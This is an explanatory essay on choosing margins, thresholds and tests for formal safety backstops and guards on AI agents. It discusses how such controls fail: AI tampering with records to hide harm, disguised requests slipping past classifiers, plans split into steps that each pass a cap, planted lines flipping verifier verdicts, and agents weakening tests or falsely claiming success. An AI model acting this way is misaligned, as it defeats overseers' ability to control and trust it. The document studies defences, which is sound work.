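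To keep the risk from model error below 10⁻³, a plan with a per-step error rate ε of 10⁻⁴ could have only ten steps. A plan with 10,000 steps would need a per-step error rate of about 10⁻⁷. Splitting that plan into 100 stages of 100 steps and verifying each separately doesn't reduce the risk by itself, because 100 stages that are each 99% reliable are still only 37% reliable together. Shorter stages help if the operators correct the model with new data between stages, or stop before an error does damage.

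To handle errors in the world model, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on a runtime monitor, which hands control to a more conservative system if what happens differs from what the model predicted. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified error bound. A monitor could still have detected when real shots departed from the simulation.

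If a monitor caught 99% of the errors in the vaccine plan in time, the effective error rate would fall to 10⁻⁶ and the bound would rise from 37% to 99%. Monitoring seems useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. One critic of Ammann's essay liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

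### A bound that does not require knowing the true model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a more principled way to decide which models to drop. It compares the models to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows who. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is always a safe bound, since the right member's estimate can't be higher, but relying on it would let one eccentric member veto everything. The method therefore takes the most pessimistic estimate among the members whose theories are still credible.

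It makes four assumptions:

- the true theory is on a list of theories, which may be infinite;
- the true theory has a prior weight (its weight before any data) above zero;
- every theory gives a probability of harm for any action the AI might take;
- the system updates the weights exactly by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight.

A simpler result in the same paper also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging source. This is unrealistic, because an AI that buys filters changes the market it is observing. The result also doesn't specify how many observations are needed before the bound is guaranteed to hold.

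The more general method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the caution, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Then, if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true risk never exceeds the highest risk under any theory the method keeps. This holds for every action at every time, so the designers accept the failure probability δ once, and not again for each decision.

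Evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. The theory's weight can fall through bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of that weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one-in-twenty chance of rising twentyfold, buyers could expect to profit by selling when it did.

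In the filter example, the ratios are 1 for the full-records model, 0.09/0.99 or about 0.091 for under-reporting, and 0.01 for the hidden user. With α at 0.05, the method keeps the first two models, the bound is 10⁻⁴ and the plan passes. With α at 0.01 or less, it keeps all three, the bound is 0.1 and the plan fails. If the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails and believe the true theory's prior weight was at least 1%, α must be below 0.0005, so the plan fails.

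A longer list of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves less prior weight for each. With a million equally weighted theories and δ at 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory can still block actions with almost no support from the evidence. A δ of 1% is also high when the harm is catastrophic. If society accepts a total risk of 10⁻³ a year, the chance that the guarantee fails has to fit within that total too.

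The paper also gives a weaker bound on the risk. This bound takes the largest product of a theory's current weight and its harm probability, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Using the filter figures, with δ at 5% and the prior weight at 1%, the bound is 0.001/0.0005 = 2, or 200%. It is valid but useless here, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A low α can help deter an AI from tampering with its records. An AI might learn to alter the stock database so that shortages no longer appear in it. The theories "harm means a shortage" and "harm means a recorded shortage" predict the same data until the first time this happens, so earlier data cannot separate them, and an average could give most of the weight to the wrong one. With a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the correct one, the AI has a reason to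 avoid even the first instance.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a toy gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten features, and a hidden list determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and each pull adds some random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent favours arms it expects to give high rewards and learns about the list from each reward.

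If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling such an arm causes an explosion about half the time. This imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold C. The episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

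The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes for each setting:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost no explosions when C is small, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Averages over the theories | No explosions when C is small, frequent ones when C is larger, and generally less reward than with the list known |
| Keeps credible theories, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so few explosions and little reward, even when C is larger |
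| Keeps credible theories, α near 1 | Blocks little, so frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |

For intermediate values of α, the method performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. At C = 0.1, reward began to fall at the most permissive settings because the machine exploded before the agent could collect much.

The guardrail with access to the hidden list had a perfect world model, so its explosions at C = 0.1 did not come from too small a margin for model error. If every pull has a 10% chance of exploding, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A margin for model error cannot make up for a threshold that is too loose for the number of decisions.

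Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. (With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.) But most of the overestimates came from fairly safe arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. Anyone checking a margin should therefore look at dangerous plans separately, because a good overall record can hide errors on them.

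The experiment also guaranteed the most important assumption, since the true list was always among the 1,024. An appendix to the paper describes what can happen when the truth is not among the candidates. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, a typical difference of about 32 between the numbers of heads and tails gives odds of hundreds of billions to one in favour of one false theory. With more tosses, the odds will eventually reverse, and they will keep reversing indefinitely. Near-certainty about which model is best is therefore no evidence that any of them is right.

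### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 paper left open how to stop the method from being far too cautious. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One suggestion was to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against such theories.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the same general kind of guardrail for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It adds that the guardrail can refuse to answer a question whose premise has almost no probability, especially where harm could result, because estimates that depend on such a premise become unreliable or undefined. This is a sensible margin for strange requests, but it could also block contingency planning, which usually starts from an unlikely event.

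In their 2026 paper on an AI trained only to estimate probabilities, Bengio and colleagues no longer use the most pessimistic credible theory. They set the average over all theories as the system's target and add a margin for how far the trained network's estimate may be from that average. If the threshold is 0.001 and the estimate could be off by 0.0002, the guardrail should require an estimate below 0.0008.

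This allowance is much easier to manage than a worst case, but it covers only errors in calculating the average. Even a correctly calculated average may be wrong about the world. The allowance also has to be smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁷ and an allowance of 10⁻⁴, no estimate could pass.

The true model must still be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing models of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, with a strong preference for short ones. This makes the assumption more believable, but it would make the 2024 bound unusable. If every extra bit of description halves a theory's prior weight, a theory that needs 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, starts with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. Averaging avoids the need for such an α but requires trusting the weights. The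 paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for averaging to identify the relevant hazards.

### When the model cannot tell safe from dangerous

All these methods assume the models can distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones at least roughly. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's article doubted this for software. Suppose someone wants a screen that reliably shows which programs are running on their computer. An AI could defeat this by exploiting a "zero-day", a flaw the software's makers don't know about. The reader asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day in advance, or whether people would have to verify all the software and hardware. A later reviewer of the article thought the objection was valid.

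Another critic of the framework pointed out that being conservative does not help if the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden flaw, because a cautious verifier will then block all code. Distinguishing the two may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI under control has.

Suppose one program in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden flaw, but the model can't distinguish it from the others and assigns each program a risk of 0.1%. A threshold of 0.01% blocks all 1,000 programs, and a threshold of 1% allows all 1,000, including the dangerous one. No margin can separate the dangerous program from the rest, because a margin only moves the threshold and every program has the same estimated risk. The scheduling software for the vaccine plan's 200 copies could have this problem.

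*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that for some policies, no perfect guardrail can exist. This depends only on the policy, so better engineering can't help, and using a language model as the guard runs into the same limit. The result is a reason to expect some mistakes, but it sets no minimum on their average number, so a guardrail may still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

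Defenders of the framework reply that the verifier can judge actions instead of whole programs. It would reject any action that *might* exploit an unknown flaw, and training would push the AI towards simple actions that are easy to check. This may work, but critics question how much useful work the AI could still do. Defenders also argue that a model has to predict only the variables in the specification. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate, and a limit on copying to outside computers might not need a very detailed model either. One critic answered that almost anything in the world can affect a safety variable, so predicting those variables well may be as hard as predicting everything.

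The more convincing answer is to set the limit where the world model is reliable. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, described this approach for machines that make DNA. If the machines make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board, nobody needs to predict which sequences are dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail* similarly favours controlling an agent's actions at the system's boundary over judging the text that requests them. For the vaccine schedulers, the equivalent would be a network connection that can carry orders in a fixed format but physically cannot carry a copy of the AI. This makes the system less flexible, and it does not limit the effects of the orders themselves.

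### Are sound bounds too loose to use?

A bound is sound if the true risk never exceeds it. A sound bound is vacuous if it gives no information, like the 200% bound above. The critic who thought monitoring was pointless for anyone who believes in a guarantee also called it "risible" to claim that bounds on real systems can be sound without being vacuous. The critic had attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted, and wanted to see a working demonstration before arguing about details.

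Ammann, drawing on discussions with Dalrymple, replies that a bound has to be accurate but not exact. A model can establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, having complete data on the starting conditions, or modelling every small underlying process. Ammann's test for viruses, which also rules out some gene therapies, works this way.

That answers the objection that useful bounds are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that they will be tight enough. Tightness varies a great deal with the subject. For filters, officials could add up the capacity of every machine that uses them. If the machines can take at most 80 filters, then 80 is a sound bound on what other users need, even if they will probably use 30. The bound is loose, and the ministry can calculate that relying on it would probably leave 50 filters unused.

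A sound bound is much harder to find for human psychology. When a critic asked Ammann for one, another reader suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, letting the AI send one bit per use, and stopping after N uses. The reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI could leak extra bits through the timing of its answers. Even if the bound is sound, an AI that can give only a limited number of yes-or-no answers is of little use to a ministry during an epidemic.

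*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This is a fair point against the view that the world is too chaotic to model, but it doesn't show that people could read the AI's model or that a verifier could prove anything with it. The paper accepts that there may be a trade-off between readable models and accurate ones. It also allows one system to use rigorous models for its machinery and weaker ones for its dealings with society. Designers can then set a narrow margin for a fermenter and a wide one for the filter market.

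### A procedure for choosing the margin

The calculations above suggest an order of work for whoever sets the margin.

1. List what the world model could be wrong about. Give probabilities where there are data to support them and ranges where there are not.
2. For each combination of values in the ranges, average the risk over the models that have weights. Keep the highest average.
3. Calculate the worst case and the trimmed worst case as well. If all the rules agree about the plan, the choice between them doesn't matter.
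4. If they disagree, find the model responsible. In the filter example it is the hidden-user model, and a few phone calls to subcontractors may settle more than any argument about rules.
5. Charge the plan for every model left out. The true risk is at most the total weight of the dropped models plus the highest risk among those that remain, provided the weights are right.
6. Add the chance that the model fails during the plan, and shorten the plan or improve the monitoring if that chance is too high.

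The fifth step corrects the tempting mistake of ignoring the 1% chance that the dropped hidden-user model is right. Including that chance raises the estimated risk from 10⁻⁴ to 0.0101, ten times the threshold. The analysts could safely drop the model only if its weight were below about 0.0009. This test uses the total weight, so splitting a model into ten versions doesn't change the result.

If the rules still disagree, the choice between them should depend on whether the harm can be reversed. For a shortage that people can put right within a month, the average is reasonable. Permanent harm can't average out over later plans, so a prediction of disaster from a credible model should be enough to reject the plan, even if that model has a low weight.

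If even doing nothing fails, the margin may be too wide. Suppose the analysts add a model in which the essential medicine has a 10% chance of running out whatever the AI does. Every plan, including staying switched off, then has a worst-case risk of at least 10%. Comparing each plan with inaction within each model can fix this. If the risk in that model is 10.01% with the plan and 10% without it, the plan adds only 10⁻⁴. In an epidemic, though, inaction may fail because it really is dangerous, so the analysts should check whether one pessimistic model is responsible. Some specifications, such as ARIA's example, already compare plans with inaction, so inaction always passes. For these, a better test of the margin is a small routine plan, such as reordering last month's supplies.

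Another sign is that very different plans get nearly the same bound. If an order for five filters and an order for 50 both get a bound of 0.1, that figure reflects the analysts' ignorance rather than the plans.

Surprises that none of the models allowed for are a sign that the margin is too narrow. Suppose each model predicts a range for weekly demand that should be right 99% of the time. Over 100 predictions, even a good model will miss about once. If even the best model in the set misses six times, the truth is probably outside the set, because a good model would miss that often less than one time in 1,000. Changing the weights won't help then, because every model is wrong. Weights that keep swinging from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in another are a similar warning, as with the fair coin. The ministry should widen the ranges or add new models before it relies on another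 bound, and the conservative backup should run the plan until then.

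## Testing for both kinds of error

Once officials have chosen a measure, a threshold and a margin, they can test the backstop on plans they already know to be good or dangerous. A few hundred good plans are enough to measure how much it reduces usefulness. But in practice they can't test enough dangerous plans to show that it is strict enough, so that claim has to rest on a proof or an argument.

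### Building the two test sets

One set contains valuable plans that should pass. Testers can draw these from past orders, schedules and factory conversions that turned out well, rewriting them as plans an AI might submit. The set should include enough emergency plans to measure their rejection rate separately, since the overall rate can be low even when nearly all of them are rejected. It should also include plans that a limit's wording seems to rule out, such as cancer treatment under a rule against crossing the body's boundary.

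The other set contains catastrophic plans that should fail. Few real examples exist, so testers have to write most of them, starting from accident reports, near misses and the ideas of people hired to defeat the limits. The most informative ones differ from a good plan in as few ways as possible. The two versions of the vaccine plan are such a pair, since both buy 40% of the filters, run 200 copies and commit to one strain. A backstop that treats them alike is responding to these shared features rather than to what makes one version catastrophic.

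Several recent tests of AI agents use matched cases. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), two branches of a task are identical up to the decision that matters for safety. *AgentBoundary* (2026) groups tasks in fours, with the same tools and workflow but different facts about what the agent may do. This helps distinguish an agent that can't do the task from one that misjudges what it may do.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) adapts desktop-computer tasks that the tested agent could already complete. It leaves each instruction unchanged but alters the computer so that a tempting shortcut would do damage, while keeping a safe route open. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the test adds other browsing history that should survive. Automatic checks then examine the files and settings. In 37.8% of runs across 45 such tasks, the agent did what the user asked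 but also caused damage.

Testers should also keep the set of plans fixed. An AI that has worked under a backstop for a while will probably stop proposing plans it expects the backstop to reject, so the rejection rate will fall even though the missing plans would have been just as valuable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that change database records, avoided this problem by replaying the same 3,456 proposals from three models under each guard. It paired harmful changes in the database with harmless ones.

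A guard that scores well on one test set may do worse on another. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tried an existing guard whose designers had reported 84% accuracy on their own test, and it reached 58% on the new one, though part of the drop may be because the new test has three possible verdicts instead of two. In *SafeHarbor*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had an AI disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, and the share that the safety classifier Llama Guard detected fell from 90% to 30%. The dangerous set should therefore include disguised plans, and whoever tunes the limits shouldn't see all of it.

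### Plotting one error against the other

For each level of strictness, testers measure the share of good plans that the backstop rejects and the share of dangerous plans that it approves, then plot the pair as one point on a graph. They need to compute the verifier's bound u(π) only once for each plan, and can then vary the threshold ε. A guard that only allows or blocks gives a single point. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that monitors output a probability of violation instead, so that operators can choose the trade-off.

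A backstop's missed dangers can be plotted against its false rejections at each level of strictness, which gives a curve. At one end the backstop approves everything, so it makes no false rejections but misses every danger. At the other end it rejects everything, so it misses no dangers but rejects every safe plan. Deciding by coin toss, with any bias, gives a point on the straight line between those ends. A useful backstop's curve lies below that line, closer to the corner where both errors are zero. Changing the strictness trades one error for the other along the curve, and a better measure moves the whole curve closer to that corner. A cap on the share of filters bought would do no better than a coin toss on the matched vaccine plans, because any cap would approve both plans in a pair or reject both.

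Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, varied the strictness of a guard that is fairly close to a formal backstop. They recorded runs of an agent and used them to build a simple world model, consisting of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities exactly, then calculated the chance that the agent would stay safe from its current state. The guard halted the agent if that chance was below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, the results were:

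| Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut unsafe runs by three-quarters and completed tasks by half. Raising it again to 0.9 halved both. Stopping half of the remaining runs at random would have had the same effect, so the last step made the guard stricter but no better at distinguishing safe runs from unsafe ones. When the guard warned the agent at 0.9 instead of halting it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. Halting at 0.3 led to about as many completed tasks but twice as many unsafe runs.

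The same thresholds gave very different results in simulated driving. On safe drives from six scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The sample is small, but a threshold that seems moderate for kitchen tasks was clearly useless for driving.

### What tests can and cannot establish

If a backstop rejects 15 of 300 good plans, its true false-rejection rate is probably between 3% and 8%. This 95% confidence interval assumes that the test plans are a fair sample of real ones. It is narrow enough to judge whether the backstop is as useful as people need. The interval is much wider for small groups of plans. If the backstop rejects 15 of 30 good emergency plans, the true rate for such plans could be between about 31% and 69%. Testers can narrow the interval by collecting more plans.

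Dangerous plans are harder. Suppose the backstop blocks all 300 of them. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 300 tests, the chance of seeing no misses falls to 5% when the miss rate p is about 1%. So 300 tests without a miss make a rate above 1% implausible but can't distinguish 0.9% from zero. In general, no misses in n tests puts the rate below about 3/n. Establishing a limit of 10⁻⁷ would take some 30 million tests without a miss. At one test a second, they would last nearly a year, and each would need a new plan sampled without bias from those the AI will actually make.

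A backstop needs less testing if dangerous plans are rare, but the risk estimate then depends on how rare they are. If only one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss rate of one in 1,000 brings the risk per plan down to 10⁻⁷, and 3,000 dangerous test plans could establish that miss rate. The figure of one in 10,000 could change with the next AI model. The estimate also assumes that dangerous plans arrive at random. An AI that searches for plans the backstop will approve could get dangerous ones through more often than the tested miss rate suggests.

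Repeating the same test cases gives less evidence of a guard's safety than running the same number of independent tests. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the best guard allowed no unsafe changes in 1,600 harmful trials. Because these were 80 different cases run 20 times each, they suggest a miss rate below about 4%, rather than the 0.2% that 1,600 independent tests would suggest. Zheng and colleagues then tried five hazards that the guard's conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to rely on it. All five got past the guard in every trial, and repeating the original 80 cases could never have revealed them.

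Product developers face the same imbalance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that checks a coding agent's actions. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents but only 52 real dangerous ones, because each of those requires an agent to attempt something dangerous and somebody to record it. The guard blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions, which puts the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. It missed 17% of the dangerous ones, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

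The dangerous set is still worth having because a single miss would all but refute a claim that the miss rate is one in ten million. If that claim were true, the chance of any miss in 300 tests would be only 0.003%. Passing all 300 tests would barely support the claim, so support has to come from a proof that covers every plan in the world model, together with an argument that the model and the specification are right.

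### How many good plans does each catch cost?

Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and all the others are good. A backstop detects 99% of the dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of a million plans:

| | Dangerous | Good |
|---|---|---|
| **Backstop rejects** | 99 | 49,995 |
| **Backstop approves** | 1 | 949,905 |

The backstop blocks about 500 good plans for each dangerous one, so a blocked plan has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The test sets don't show this because they contain equal numbers of good and dangerous plans. With 300 of each, the same backstop would reject 297 dangerous plans and 15 good ones, so 95% of its rejections would be correct.

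A backstop that raises 500 false alarms for every real one may still be worth using. If each false alarm costs £1 million and the catastrophe would cost £10 billion, the false alarms cost £500 million in total, and the loss prevented is 20 times as large. But at that ratio, sending every rejected plan to a person for a second opinion would work poorly, because the reviewer would see hundreds of false alarms before a real one.

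Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens then. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse a coding agent's requests, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic guard blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the guard, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions.

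Testers also have to specify whether they count errors per step or per plan. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step. If a guard wrongly rejects 0.4% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a plan of 200 harmless steps has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's agent can look for another way after a block, so it needs only one retry after most false alarms. A backstop that rejected the whole plan after any false alarm would block more than half of harmless plans of that length.

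Rejections from several limits add up in a similar way. If three limits each independently reject 5% of good plans, together they reject 14%. On a test set of 300 good plans, that is about 43 rejections, though the number could be anywhere from 15 to 45 depending on how much the limits overlap. Testers can measure the overlap by recording every limit that a plan fails, not just the first. A plan that fails both the acquisition limit and the replication limit will still be rejected if officials loosen only one of them.

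The same arithmetic can make a set of limits look safer than it is. If each of the three limits misses 10% of dangerous plans, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous plans get past all three. But the limits share a world model, and if that model leaves out a subcontractor, they may all miss the same plans. The combined miss rate could then be as high as 10%. When limits tend to err on the same plans, assuming independence overstates false rejections and understates missed dangers.

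### Finding the cause of a false rejection

A backstop can reject a good plan because of the limit's wording, a coarse world model, the margin, or a verifier that couldn't find a proof. Each cause needs a different fix. Whoever writes a test set knows the facts of every plan in it, so testers can start from those facts and add the possible sources of error one at a time.

1. Apply the limit to the true outcome, with no forecasting. If the good plan still fails, the wording is at fault.
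2. Estimate the plan's risk by simulating it many times in the world model, without any margin. If the risk is above the threshold, the world model is too coarse or simply wrong.
3. Add the margin. If the plan fails only now, the margin is responsible.
4. If the estimated risk is still below the threshold, the plan is acceptable even by the backstop's own standards, and the verifier has failed to prove it.

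The harmless vaccine plan could fail for any of these reasons. With a risk threshold of 10⁻³, the results might be:

| Cause | What the tests find |
|---|---|
| Wording | A 10% cap rejects the order for 40% of the filters, although other users have a year's stock |
| World model | The model lumps two sizes of filter together and predicts a 2% risk of a shortage in the size that the plan doesn't use |
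| Margin | The risk is 10⁻⁶ according to the sales records, but 0.1 in the worst case, with a hidden user |
| Verifier | Simulations with the margin included give a risk of 10⁻⁴, but the verifier can prove only that it is below 10⁻² |

Simulation works well for a threshold of 10⁻³. A threshold of 10⁻⁷ would need either tens of millions of runs or a method that samples rare events more often. Running that many simulations is practical if the model is fast. If part of the margin is a range without probabilities, testers have to search that range for the worst case, because random sampling may miss it. Testers should also repeat the tests after each repair, because a plan can have more than one problem.

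Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows how much a guard's wording can matter. Suppose an agent has checked a set of data and wants to release it, but someone changes the record before the release goes through. The change may be a routine audit note or a note that the data failed a test. One guard blocks the release if anything in the database has changed, another if that record has changed, and a third only if the conditions for a safe release no longer hold. All three blocked the release after every harmful change that the experiment's written conditions covered. After harmless changes, they blocked 100%, 80% and 0% of releases, respectively.

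The two cruder guards also stopped three of the five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, while the precise guard stopped none, so they are more useful than they seem. Crude wording can protect against dangers that nobody listed. Testers should check what else it stops before replacing it.

Missing information causes false rejections even when the rules are formal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied five formal rules to recorded attacks on AI agents. The rules flagged about 70% of the attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Most detections came from classing an action as risky, because the recordings rarely included the approvals and times needed to tell whether it was allowed. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists delayed events as another cause of false positives, along with incomplete specifications and legitimate changes of plan.

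*StepGuard* (2026) sorted a learned guard's 307 false positives by cause. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6%, and cases where the agent safely handled something suspicious made up another 25.7%. In both groups, the guard reacted to a warning sign rather than to the outcome, much as a cap on purchases does.

### Measurements from guards on AI agents

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error on the same runs. They turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 conditional rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. They then gave an agent 100 new tasks, each with a planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

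Abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or false claims of success, fell from 69.0% of runs to 26.7%. Reviewers found that the rules improved safety in 129 runs, 100 of them without losing any legitimate work. They also found that the rules made the agent lose legitimate work in 55 runs, including the other 29 where safety improved. The share of runs in which the agent did everything right still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, which shows that a guard can make an agent more useful overall despite causing false rejections.

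These results have some limits. The reviewers could tell which runs used the rules, and the rules were only instructions, which the agent could ignore. Every task also contained a planted problem. Most real tasks have no such problem, so there would be fewer dangers to prevent, and the loss of legitimate work could matter more.

Liu and colleagues' SafeHarbor sends requests that look clearly harmless down a fast path and the rest to a language model for a slower check. Raising the score needed for the fast path from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share of harmful requests that slipped through it from as much as 6.25% to almost zero, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that qualified to about 10%. The other harmless requests had to wait for the slower check, which could still approve them. For most plans, a delay does much less harm than a rejection, though perhaps not in an epidemic.

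In the same study, Liu and colleagues removed the exceptions for harmless requests from SafeHarbor's rules. This traded one error for the other, as refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.2% to 94.3% and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.1% to 25.0%. When they instead flattened the structure the system uses to find the relevant rule, the trade-off itself got worse because both errors increased. Refusals of harmful requests fell to 48.9%, and refusals of harmless ones rose to 37.3%.

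Anthropic's guard for its coding agent also checks actions in two stages. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the actions it flagged cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

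Other guards have had smaller effects. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's desktop tasks, the best guard cut damaging runs from 37.8% to 33.3% but left the share of safe successes unchanged, since it rescued one run and stopped another that would have succeeded. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) checked agents' actions in 400 scenarios and cut unsafe ones from 10.6% to 7.1%, with about 2% false positives and no loss of completed tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for robots and found that the share of safe tasks completed was closely tied to the false-positive rate. Showing one guard the robot's camera image cut its false positives from 26.8% to 18.1%, but adding images also let more attacks through.

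Most of these guards are learned, so they provide only indirect evidence about formal backstops. A learned guard can change its verdict when someone rewords a request, as Llama Guard did, but a proof about a plan's effects doesn't depend on how the AI describes the plan. A formal backstop misses dangers when its specification or world model is wrong. It also rejects safe plans when nobody can find a proof that they are safe, an error learned guards don't make. These tests also mostly cover deleted files and leaked data, which are far more common than catastrophes and easier to recognise.

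Zheng and colleagues' database guards and Wang and colleagues' model-checked guard more closely resemble a backstop against catastrophe, but neither comes near the guarantees one would need. Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 recorded runs. To be 95% confident that the calculated probability was within 0.1 of the truth, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. A stronger guarantee on the household tasks would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even those guarantees would not cover a model whose states were too coarse.

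### Signs that a limit no longer binds

A backstop can pass all its tests and later stop restraining anything if the AI or its operators find plans that meet the limit without reducing the danger. The most common pattern is a series of small steps that each pass but together exceed the limit. Testers can look for this pattern by adding up everything the backstop has approved for the same purpose, regardless of who carried it out, and applying the limit to the total. They can also split each dangerous plan in the test set into parts and submit them separately. If every part passes, the backstop has missed the plan. *StepGuard* attributes 17.5% of its guard's misses to risks that build up over several steps.

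Plans that cluster just under the limit are another sign. If the cap is 10% and most orders used to be between 2% and 6%, a sudden cluster of orders at 9.9% suggests that planners are sizing them to fit under the cap. That may be innocent, since a planner who needs 12% might reasonably settle for 9.9%. It is more worrying if purchases of a close substitute rise at the same time, or if orders start to come from buyers who have never needed filters before.

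A fall in rejections could mean that the AI has learned to make safer plans or to get round the limit. Replaying the frozen test plans shows whether the backstop has changed. If it still rejects the old dangerous plans, testers should check whether other users are running short of filters and how much the AI still controls after its tasks end. If these outcomes get worse while every plan passes, the limit is measuring the wrong thing.

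The AI's records sometimes improve when nothing else has. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, one rule depended on where a piece of information had come from, and a single planted line reversed the verdict on 94–99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. The ministry should therefore check some of the AI's records against a source the AI can't edit, such as the suppliers' invoices or the data centre's electricity meter.

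## Adjusting strictness from observed results

Once testers know that a limit rejects too many good plans or misses too many dangerous ones, somebody has to decide how far to move it. The simplest method is to begin with a limit so strict that the AI does nothing, then relax it until the AI does something useful. Researchers have also developed rules that adjust the limit automatically after each result. These rules suit frequent, minor harms but are a poor way to set a limit against catastrophe, because they depend on observed losses to correct the limit.

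### Tuning by hand

An AI under an impact penalty picks the plan whose value minus λ times its impact is highest, so a larger weight λ makes it more cautious. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against lowering λ from a very high value to get useful work from a low-impact AI, though they call this the most obvious method. Nobody knows the right weight, so nobody knows how fast to approach it. An operator could lower λ a million times while the AI still does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

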